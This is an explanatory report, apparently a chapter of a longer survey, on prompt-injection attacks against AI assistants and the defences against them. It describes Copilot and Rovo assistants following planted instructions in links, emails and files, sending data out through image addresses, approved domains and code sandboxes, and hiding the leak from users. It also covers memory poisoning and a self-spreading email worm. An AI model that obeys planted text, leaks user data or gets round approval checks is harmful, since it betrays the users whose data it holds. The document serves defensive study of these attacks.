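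In June 2026 the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, a data leak from the enterprise search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), Varonis combined three bugs that could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar details and indexed files from a victim who clicked one link. The emails could include one-time login codes. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious websites were unlikely to catch it.

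The link itself contained text written by a stranger, as with links that open a conversation with a message already typed, so Copilot treated that text as a request from its user.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, again recorded no exploitation and a completed fix. Varonis had found a similar one-click flaw, called Reprompt, in the personal version of Copilot. The Next Web reports that Microsoft received details of Reprompt in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. The enterprise version was supposed to have stronger safeguards, but SearchLeak got past them five months later.

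**Atlassian Rovo.** Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for its products, including Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. A hidden instruction in the guide causes Rovo to send tickets and documents to an outside website through its tool for opening web addresses, without asking for approval. When the user returns to the conversation, it shows the suggested ticket changes and no sign of the leak.

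Turning off web search for the whole organisation did not prevent this. It removed one way for outside text to enter, but Rovo kept the tool for opening search results, through which data could still leave. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displayed images from outside addresses, which gave data a second way out.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. That is fair if ordinary use includes uploading a file from the web, although the victim still has to choose the attacker's file. The company adds that planted text could also arrive in a customer's support ticket, in which case the victim would not have to choose a file.

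This case has weaker support than the Copilot cases because the only account comes from PromptArmor, which found the flaw and sells AI risk assessment services. PromptArmor says it reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number and thanks. It says that after more than two months and several reminders, it had heard nothing further and the flaw still worked. Atlassian may have fixed it since.

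Rovo's tool would open any address the model composed. In 2025, Anthropic chose a stricter design for the web-fetching tool it offers to developers using its Claude models. Claude could open only addresses that the user had supplied or that had appeared in earlier results. Anthropic's documentation warned that some risk of leaks remained, and a 2026 report described a leak through this tool too.

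**CoSnitch.** Varonis reported another Copilot flaw, in the web version, to Microsoft in December 2025. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, one click on a link was enough to start the leak. If a victim had connected nothing to Copilot, the leak was limited to what they had told it in conversation, but if they had connected Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, it could include the contents of all three. Since the flaw was the same in both cases, the difference in harm came entirely from the first of Willison's conditions.

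Microsoft (2026) published its advisory on a flaw in Copilot Web on 18 August, almost seven months after reserving a catalogue number for it on 21 January. TechRadar could only speculate about how Microsoft fixed the flaw. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused it.

Grok, xAI's assistant, appeared on Willison's list for December 2024 and in another leak report in August 2026.

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security, and the same team had found EchoLeak. Each attack began with an email that the victim did not need to open. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions did not block any of the three attacks.

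Three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot let data out by different routes. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most detailed public summary. In one flaw, Copilot put confidential information in the address of an image, and Microsoft's Bing service passed the information on when it fetched the image. In another, Copilot saved an office document containing a link, and the data left when Microsoft's background software processed the document. In the third, data left through the closed environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft had documented a block on outbound traffic there, but the block failed (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026).

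In the image and document flaws, Microsoft's own services made the requests that carried the data out, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers could easily have missed them. The flaws also show that a list of approved destinations is not enough if an approved service will fetch an address chosen by an attacker.

Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, the document flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. For almost two months after the first fix, the same kind of email could still have leaked the same data through either of the other two flaws. Faisal points out that Copilot had gained the ability to work with images, documents and code, and that each ability had become a new way for data to leak.

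Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the sequence of leaks and fixes supports it. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in 2025 and a leak through Bing by early June 2026, and Cato reported another leak through Bing later that summer.

Some repairs have also been slower than most of those on Willison's 2025 list. Microsoft took about five months to fix Reprompt and eight to fix CoSnitch. It fixed the ReLeak flaws in between 28 and 109 days, depending on when in the summer Cato reported each one. These few cases, nearly all from one vendor, don't establish a trend, but they show that a flaw can remain usable for months after a company learns about it. Customers usually don't know about the flaw during that time.

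### What the severity scores measure

Microsoft rated SearchLeak "Critical" but scored it 6.5 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak and 8.8 for CoSnitch. These scores do not rank the flaws by how much data each could expose, as the details Microsoft published for SearchLeak and those for CoSnitch in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) show.

The scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard. For flaws of this type, it adds a number for impact to a number for how easy the attack is, and rounds the total up to one decimal place:

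Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Ease = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly mean whether an attacker can read data, change it, or interrupt the service. Each is 0.56 for a high loss and 0 for none. U is 0.62 if the victim has to do something, such as click a link, and 0.85 otherwise. The other numbers in the formula for ease apply to any attack that can be carried out over a network without special difficulty or an account.

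| | Impact | Ease | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| SearchLeak, if it had needed no click | 3.6 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| CoSnitch | 5.9 | 2.8 | 8.8 |

Requiring a click therefore lowers the score of a pure data leak by one point. The Hacker News reported that SearchLeak scored 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database, but The Next Web checked the database and found 6.5. Someone may have calculated the higher score without accounting for the click.

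CoSnitch received a higher severity score than SearchLeak only because Microsoft rated the loss of integrity and availability as high for CoSnitch and as none for SearchLeak. Both received the same confidentiality rating, and both needed a click. Microsoft may have rated CoSnitch higher because it could also write to Copilot's saved memory. The higher score does not mean that CoSnitch could have leaked more data, and a company with sensitive files in Microsoft 365 might reasonably have worried more about SearchLeak.

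A severe flaw can also be unlikely to be exploited. ExploitDog lists EchoLeak with a severity score of 9.3, but an automated system estimates only a 0.65 percent chance that attackers will use it in the next 30 days. Both numbers can be right, because EchoLeak would have been very damaging if someone had used it, but Microsoft had already repaired the only copy of the service that an attacker could reach.

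### Demonstrations reported as attacks

News stories often make it hard to tell whether anyone stole data. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reports on SearchLeak, which researchers had demonstrated and Microsoft had listed as unexploited. The page's description correctly credits researchers, but a reader who saw only the headline would assume that criminals were responsible.

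ReLeak received similar coverage two days after its disclosure. The full headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) called it a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". In security reporting, a campaign normally means a series of real attacks by one group, but the hackers here were Cato's staff, who had reported the flaws to Microsoft months before.

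The confusion can spread into records that researchers use. *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes SearchLeak as "directly causing harm through unauthorized data exfiltration", although nobody is known to have used it to steal data. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, but a count of thefts based on such entries would still include at least one unconfirmed theft.

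Claims that no one was harmed also need checking. The introduction to Faisal's article credits Microsoft with saying that ReLeak affected no customers, but the article itself says that Cato knew of no affected customers, which is a weaker claim. Microsoft runs the service and can search its records for signs of misuse. Cato and Varonis have much less to search, so their failure to find victims is weaker evidence.

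Microsoft marked SearchLeak as not exploited on 4 June 2026, before Varonis's findings reached the press on 15 June, and has not revised the advisory since, so the entry reflects only what Microsoft knew on 4 June. It would be hard to prove that nobody had used the flaw, because the request that carries data out may look like an ordinary search or image request. It appears that these leaks were possible in products that many companies used, and that no public evidence shows a theft through any of them.

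### An experiment on 28 models

Product reports describe attacks that worked, usually after a researcher had spent time getting them to work, so they don't show how often a typical attempt would succeed. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 28 models available that year.

The researchers built an agent for an imaginary company. It could fetch web pages and search the company's internal documents, which contained a made-up secret about a project. They asked it to summarise a blog post on a site they controlled. The post contained hidden instructions to look up the secret and send it to their server. The agent had no plugin for sending messages, so it could send the secret only in a web request made with the tool that had fetched the post.

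Rall and colleagues wrote the hidden text in 89 ways and used 12 versions of each, including the original, for a total of 1,068 attempts per model. They counted an attempt as a success only if the secret reached their server.

The attack succeeded 72.4 percent of the time on Grok 4. The next highest rates were 29.1 percent on Inception's Mercury and 28.3 percent on the largest Qwen model. More than half of the 28 models had rates below 2 percent, and the attack never succeeded on six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-nano. The average across all 28 was 7.5 percent, with Grok 4 alone accounting for about a third of the successes.

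Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, while size was a poor guide. Rall and colleagues found no clear correlation between the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, and its success rate. Four families in the test included a smaller and a larger model of the same generation:

| Family | Smaller model | Attack success | Larger model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
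| Qwen3 | 33 billion parameters | 8.2% | 235 billion | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 | 109 billion | 14.8% | 402 billion | 10.1% |
| Hermes 4 | 70 billion | 6.0% | 405 billion | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss | 21 billion | 1.0% | 117 billion | 0.0% |

The larger model did better in three families and much worse in the fourth, so a developer could not have assumed that a bigger model would be safer.

Rall and colleagues attribute the strong resistance of OpenAI's models to their training on ranked instructions. This is plausible, since the hidden text came from a tool and the training teaches models to give such text the lowest priority. But the experiment didn't compare models with and without this training, and models from Google and Amazon resisted about as well.

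Disguising the hidden text made the attack less successful. Undisguised versions worked more than 12 percent of the time on average, and success generally fell as the disguise got heavier, often because the model could no longer understand the instructions. Rall and colleagues think disguises would help an attacker more against a product with a filter, which their agent did not have. Some of the most successful texts used tricks that had been public since at least 2023.

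The test favoured the attacker in several ways. All three of Willison's conditions held in every attempt. The researchers sent the agent straight to their page, so the page did not have to rank in a search. The hidden text also used the secret project's name, which an outsider might not know. The rates therefore estimate only how often a model leaks the data after reading a page written to extract it, with no other safeguard in place.

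Other features of the test worked against the attacker. The team tried each version only once per model, although the same text can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. An attacker who can send a hundred emails doesn't need a high success rate. If each email had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63 percent.

Some of the small models may have had a leak rate of zero because they could not complete the steps of the attack, rather than because they recognised the hidden text as something to ignore. To leak the secret, a model had to search the documents, put the result into an address and make the request. The test recorded only whether the secret arrived, so it can't show which of these reasons explains a zero.

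Rall and colleagues conclude that, without adequate defences, an attacker who knows which model a company uses can "reliably exfiltrate sensitive data". Their results support this for Grok 4 and, with repeated attempts, for perhaps a dozen other models, but not for the six that never leaked the secret. The most general result concerns the agent's design, since 22 of the 28 models leaked the secret at least once through a tool whose only purpose was to read web pages.

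## Blocking the routes by which data leaves

Some developers assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what a fooled model can do. These limits range from simply switching off a feature, such as image display, to tracking every piece of data through the assistant and checking it before anything is sent out. They all either take features away from users or give them extra questions to answer.

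### Pictures, addresses, approvals and accounts

An assistant that never loads pictures from outside servers can't leak data through a picture's address. The user loses photographs in answers, which is a small loss in an email summary but a large one when the user is choosing an apartment. The block also has to cover every program that displays the assistant's output. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. Those emails could contain pictures from outside servers, and data could leak when the user opened the email.

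Many products load pictures and pages only from a list of approved addresses. An attacker then needs an approved site that will pass the data on, and researchers have found several. Superhuman's email assistant allowed pictures from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form that stores what it receives. Superhuman issued a fix. Salesforce's list for AgentForce still included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list and added a second check on the links its agent produces. The default list for Anthropic's Claude Cowork included Anthropic's own developer service, where an attacker could also have an account.

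People who draw up lists of sites an assistant may access tend to consider whether each site's owner is trustworthy. Someone else may still be able to read data sent to the site. A shorter list includes fewer such sites but also limits how much of the web the assistant can read.

Anthropic's web-fetching tool blocks addresses that Claude composes itself, but in 2026 Ayush Paul found that it could follow links inside pages it had already fetched. The operator of a hostile site could offer Claude many links and learn something from which ones it opened. Willison reports that by July Anthropic had stopped the tool from following such links. Claude can therefore no longer use it to click through a site.

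Developers can also make the assistant ask before it acts. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* how GitHub Copilot Chat by default runs read-only tools without asking and has the user approve the others. This protects better against unwanted changes than against leaks, because read-only tools can also leak data. Frequent approval requests wear people down, too. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded users will approve unsafe actions.

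Separate accounts limit the damage from a leak but don't stop it. For assistants that write code, Willison recommends passwords and keys that work only on test systems, with strict spending limits. A thief could do little with them, but the assistant also can't use them to repair a live system.

### What the companies' settings do

Most companies leave the strictest restrictions off by default. The table shows settings described between late 2025 and autumn 2026.

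| Product | Restriction | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode (OpenAI) | Stored copies of web pages only, no web pictures, no deep research or agent mode | Leaks through connected apps that stay enabled |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Developers choose which domains it may contact | Leaks through a permitted domain |
| Claude's web fetching (Anthropic) | Exact addresses only, with an optional list of domains | Misuse of addresses that an application copies into the user's message |
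| Antigravity (Google) | The browser opens only domains on a list | Leaks through the default list, which in November 2025 included a service that records requests |
| GitHub Copilot Chat (Microsoft) | Approval for tools that are not read-only | Leaks through tools that read the web |

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode goes furthest in blocking these routes. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and the company extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network, but the user may get old results or none. OpenAI says most people don't need the setting, and it puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some of the features that remain available without it.

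OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says that the setting is not guaranteed to stop all data from leaving. In company-managed workspaces, apps that an administrator has enabled keep working. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable an app's write actions unless they are sure that no attacker could see the result. The setting doesn't affect Codex, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat.

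Google responded differently to reports about Antigravity, its programming tool. According to Willison, the company listed data leaks through the tool's browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix, and did not pay researchers for reporting them.

### The Rule of Two and six design patterns

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a way to choose among such restrictions. It names three properties:

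- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session. If it needs all three, it must be supervised by a person or subject to some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for a leak, but property C also includes making changes, so the rule covers an agent that deletes files as well as one that leaks them.

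Meta's travel assistant reads the web (A) and knows the user's private details (B), so it must ask before it books or pays, and it can't open addresses it has composed itself. A research assistant reads the web (A) and can communicate externally (C), so it runs in a browser without the user's logins. An agent can also switch combinations partway through a task. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

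The rule is easy to apply in theory, but much depends on how well a developer restricts the third property. The travel assistant can still spend money, and its safety depends on the user reading the confirmation. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm without checking.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that apply the principle to different degrees.

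| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything | Change the content of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
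| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads without tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools | Change the content of a message |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step taken before the removal |

The action selector suits a shop's chatbot that only needs to find an order or point to a settings page, but it would be useless for answering email. The other patterns allow the assistant to do more, which also gives an attacker more opportunities. Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023 and later acknowledged a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind had found in it. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never sees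 the notes, so text injected into them can't add a step to the plan. But that text can make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the document is then sent to the attacker.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

To catch the false address, the application has to track where the address came from. Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, does this by attaching labels to data and carrying them along whenever a program combines or copies the data. One label records secrecy, meaning who may read the data, and the other records trust, meaning whether an outsider could have influenced it. *SPA* (2026) summarises the two aims as keeping sensitive data from people without permission to see it and keeping untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy input.

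Suppose Maya asks her assistant to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to her friend Priya. The emails are from a caterer, Priya and a recipe site, whose newsletter contains a planted instruction for assistants to send their users' mail to the site.

The application first has to label the emails. It can assume that an email's sender and recipient are allowed to read it, and that outsiders could have written any part of the text.

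| Item | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's request | Anyone | Yes |
| The caterer's email | Maya, the caterer | No |
| Priya's email | Maya, Priya | No |
| The newsletter | Maya, the recipe site | No |
| A summary of all three | Maya | No |

The last row follows from two rules. If the application makes z from x and y, only people who may read both x and y may read z:

Readers(z) = Readers(x) ∩ Readers(y)

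If either x or y is untrusted, so is z. Only Maya may read all three emails, so only she may read the summary.

Before sending anything, the application applies a policy. In the one that Kolluri and colleagues use for outgoing data, a message may go out if either of these is true:

1. The decision to send it and the choice of recipient came only from trusted text.
2. Every recipient may already read the data.

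If the model reads the emails directly, its whole context window becomes untrusted. An attempt to send the summary to the recipe site then fails the first test, because the newsletter could have caused it, and the second, because the site isn't allowed to read the caterer's email. The application blocks the message. But sending the summary to Priya, which Maya requested, fails both tests for the same reasons, so the application either refuses or asks Maya to approve it.

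The assistant can avoid this by withholding the emails from the model that chooses the steps. That model receives only Maya's request and a placeholder for each email. A second model without tools writes the summary, which the application stores behind another placeholder. The first model then has the application send the stored summary to Priya. Maya's request alone determined the action and the recipient, so the message passes the first test. Priya doesn't have permission to read everything in it, but Maya has decided to share it. The newsletter can still corrupt the summary, but it can't add a recipient.

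A stricter policy would require both tests, and Priya would get nothing without Maya's approval. *Flowsh* (2026) similarly explains that the looser policy lets data go to someone who lacks permission to read it only when no attacker could have influenced the decision.

### CaMeL: a program written before any outside text

CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, adds labels to the dual LLM pattern. To explain it, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) uses the example of a request to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder.

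The planning model reads only the request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, uses a second model to extract an address, and sends the reminder to that address. The second model has no tools and must return output in the format of an email address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program line by line. It records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy for that tool. If the address is on a list of Bob's known addresses, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the application can ask the user.

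In CaMeL, each label records where a value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a policy as a small piece of code that checks the requested tool call and the labels of everything in it, then allows or denies the call.

The design guarantees that outside text cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model has finished before anyone opens the email. The policies limit where the data can go. Both protections assume that the user's request is honest and that somebody has written correct policies. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that users have to write and maintain those policies, and that too many approval requests will tire them. Willison, whose design CaMeL improves on, says he struggles to think through such policies himself, despite two decades of work in application security.

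*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) tests the guarantee with machine-checked proofs. In one case, the reading model copies private notes into a reply and the plan sends it. The notes leak under the plain dual LLM pattern but not with CaMeL-style labels. The paper also shows that labels which follow data but ignore the program's branches are not enough for some plans.

Branches matter because an action can reveal something even if it contains no private data. If an assistant writes to a caterer only when Maya's calendar shows a party, the caterer learns about the party from getting any message at all. Garby and colleagues observed in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that CaMeL's interpreter tracks some of these dependencies but can miss others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, says that its version inherits the problem and that fixing it is important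 future work.

The evidence on how CaMeL affects task completion is weaker than the case for its design. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that an early version completed 67 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Their citation for this figure points to a different paper, so the figure deserves some caution.

### FIDES: one step at a time

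Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Its planning model chooses each step after seeing which data the previous one produced, instead of writing the whole program in advance. If a result is less trusted than what the model has seen so far, FIDES hides it behind a placeholder. Each step therefore still depends only on trusted text, and Maya's summary would reach Priya in the way described above.

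The planning model can also read hidden text, but FIDES then marks the model's context as untrusted, and the policies block many tools from that point on. To avoid this, the planning model can send a narrow question to a second model that has no tools. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any recent email proposes a meeting. The second model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. A hostile email can make that answer wrong, but it can't use the answer to pass on an instruction. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject a sentence.

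Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that private data cannot flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to see it. An observer might still learn a little from which tools the agent uses. The researchers considered preventing that too, but then the agent could use almost no tools with visible effects after reading private data.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policies turned off, and never with the policies on. The last result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the test set used it, so the labels fitted the attacks exactly. They also did not count attacks that only changed the text of a message.

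The next table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues' main result is that FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same policies (the second row). FIDES did worse than the unprotected agent in all four settings. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o, which often mixed up the placeholders. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent. Other losses were deliberate, because many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies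 forbid.

### Counting approvals instead of lost tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, say that agents with designs like FIDES and CaMeL complete up to 30 percent fewer tasks. They think the usual comparison is unfair because the unprotected agent can send messages and make payments without asking anyone, while real products ask for approval before many such actions. If an agent with labels asks only when a policy would otherwise block it, the user may have fewer actions to approve.

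They tested this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and measured the share of tasks that each agent finished without any approvals. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every action with consequences finished 24.3 percent. Adding labels raised this to 35.5 percent, and FIDES reached 50.1 percent. A new version called Prudentia, which tells the model the policies so that it can plan around them, reached 59.1 percent.

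Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text once. If an email lists ten errands, the user approves the email and the agent does all ten, whereas FIDES might have asked for approval ten times. This saves effort but relies more on the user's judgment, because the approval covers every line of the email, including any the user failed to notice. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users would stop harmful actions, and they leave the design of the approval screen to later work.

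### When the plan depends on what the assistant reads

As the banking failures suggest, an agent can't plan some jobs before reading, because what it reads determines what to do next. A research agent that finds an unfamiliar drug in one article needs to search for that drug. Luo and colleagues treat this dependence as a defining feature of research agents. Similarly, a programmer may want an agent to follow the installation guide on somebody else's website. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that conservative restrictions can prevent such legitimate work.

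Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen seem an even worse fit, since a plan can't name a button that the planner has never seen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) address this by having a planning model write a program that covers possible situations, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A second model identifies from the screen which situation applies. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and about half of each plan went unused in a given run.

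The researchers report that the design keeps up to 57 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance if a task counts as done when any of five attempts succeeds. On a single attempt, the figure is 28 percent. A version based on FIDES gave similar results but used about 30 times as much text as an unprotected agent, while the CaMeL version used about twice as much.

An attacker can also exploit the branches in an agent's plan. If the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it. The agent is still following its plan, but the attacker has chosen which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and it succeeded against both of the extra checks they tried. They left out CaMeL's policies because a click at a given point on a screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could be written to check.

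The usual reply to the objection is that an agent can read and replan freely as long as its consequential actions stay under control. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system in which an assistant may keep using tools after reading untrusted text, but labels determine which ones. A research agent built this way could follow any lead it found but could not pay an invoice or email a stranger afterwards. It wouldn't need a fixed plan, because the restriction applies to the payment and the email.

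This reply works well for research on public subjects, but less well when the agent also has private files, because any search or page request can carry data out. The developer then has to keep the files away from the agent, as Meta does in its research example, or cut off the live web. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode turns off deep research completely, which suggests how hard it is to keep both private files and the live web. The company says it disables features when it can't give strong guarantees about data safety.

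### Why false answers get through

None of these restrictions corrects a false answer. The newsletter in Maya's inbox could make the assistant write in its summary that the caterer had cancelled. Priya would get the false news from Maya's own account, and every check would pass because Maya had asked for a summary to be sent to Priya. A policy could require the content of messages to be trusted as well, but then the assistant could never send a summary of anyone's email.

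Luo and colleagues note that a research agent affects the outside world only through its report, so an attack on one often doesn't need to send any data out. Meta explicitly excludes misinformation from the scope of the Rule of Two. OpenAI warns that text planted in an uploaded file or a cached web page can still affect an answer in Lockdown Mode.

The answer can even lead the user to send data out by a route that the application has closed. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not inspect its final output. If a summary repeats a planted line about forwarding a file, the user may take it for advice and forward the file. They suggest scanning answers for such lines, which brings back the problem of recognising planted text.

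An application that labels text as trusted or untrusted could warn users when an answer relies on outside text. But it gives honest and invented reviews the same untrusted label, so the warning would appear on nearly every answer from the web and would not help users decide which review to believe.

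## Stored instructions, spreading messages and unwanted actions

An assistant that can't send data out can still store what a stranger told it. Suppose Maya clicks a "Summarize with AI" button under a cake recipe. The button opens her assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the recipe site as an authority on food. The assistant saves this among Maya's preferences. A month later, she asks where to order a cake for a party, and it recommends the site's bakery.

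Nothing looked wrong on the day she clicked, because the summary was accurate and no data left her account. The attack was what Microsoft calls memory poisoning, in which an outsider gets unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory and the assistant then treats them as the user's own wishes.

A stored instruction can lead to a slanted answer, a leak or an unwanted action, and it makes the harm last longer. Text that copies itself from one assistant to another spreads the harm to more people. An unwanted action, such as deleting a file or running up a large bill, does damage even if it happens only once and to one person.

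### Instructions that stay in memory

Planted text can affect later sessions only if it can make the assistant save an entry to storage that outlasts the conversation, and a later session loads that entry. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which sorts published attacks by the stages they complete, separates entries that depend on retrieval from those that don't. A planted email has no effect until a request leads the assistant to fetch it, while a saved preference that loads with every session can influence the answer to any question the user asks.

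In February 2026 Microsoft reported that real businesses were trying to plant favourable notes about themselves in the memory of AI assistants. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The companies included health services, financial sites, marketing agencies, recipe sites and a security vendor. Most of the published examples contained an instruction to treat the company as a trusted source, and the most aggressive contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store.

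The companies used "Summarize with AI" buttons like the one Maya clicked, and some of the links also reached people by email. Setting up a button took little skill. Microsoft traced the trend to free software that adds the buttons to a website, and the software's makers advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

The study counts attempts but doesn't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how much a saved note changed later recommendations. Microsoft says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, including a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier that a poisoned assistant recommended.

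Microsoft takes the number and variety of cases as a sign that the practice is already widespread. It doesn't say how many links it reviewed, so thirty-one companies in two months may not be many. But a review of email would miss any button whose link nobody had emailed. The absence of criminals is only limited reassurance, because the researchers were looking for attempts at promotion, and that search will mostly find businesses promoting themselves.

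The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, another AI-written entry in its incident monitor, puts the number of companies at more than 50, but that figure is apparently the number of prompts. It also counts the attempts as realised harm, much as the monitor's entry on SearchLeak treated a demonstration as a theft.

Security researchers have shown that attackers can also use stored instructions to steal data. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) listed persistence among seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT. The security company Radware's ZombieAgent attack planted entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. If a vendor closes the channel used to extract the data, the leak stops, but the planted entry stays in memory until somebody removes it.

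A user can often remove the stored instruction without help. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows its saved memories in its settings, where people can delete single entries or turn the feature off. But Maya would have to think to look there and recognise that she had never asked for that preference. Microsoft also worries that an assistant told to trust a site may extend that trust to the site's comments.

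### Text that copies itself

A planted instruction spreads when the assistant that follows it also copies it into something another assistant will read. Programs that copy themselves from computer to computer are called worms. The first study of a prompt injection worm was named after the Morris worm, which disrupted the internet in 1988.

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented an AI worm called "Morris II". They worked at the Israel Institute of Technology, Cornell Tech and the software company Intuit, and tested their prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA, according to Elgan in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. They targeted email assistants that stored incoming messages, retrieved some of them when drafting a new one, and could include the retrieved text in the draft. A planted message could therefore enter one person's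 mailbox and spread through that person's next email.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated results. The researchers built a closed test from 2,000 emails by 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose internal mail became public. The planted message reproduced itself and attached private details from the victim's mail, so it leaked data as it spread. In one configuration, about one in five emails written by an affected assistant took over a new assistant.

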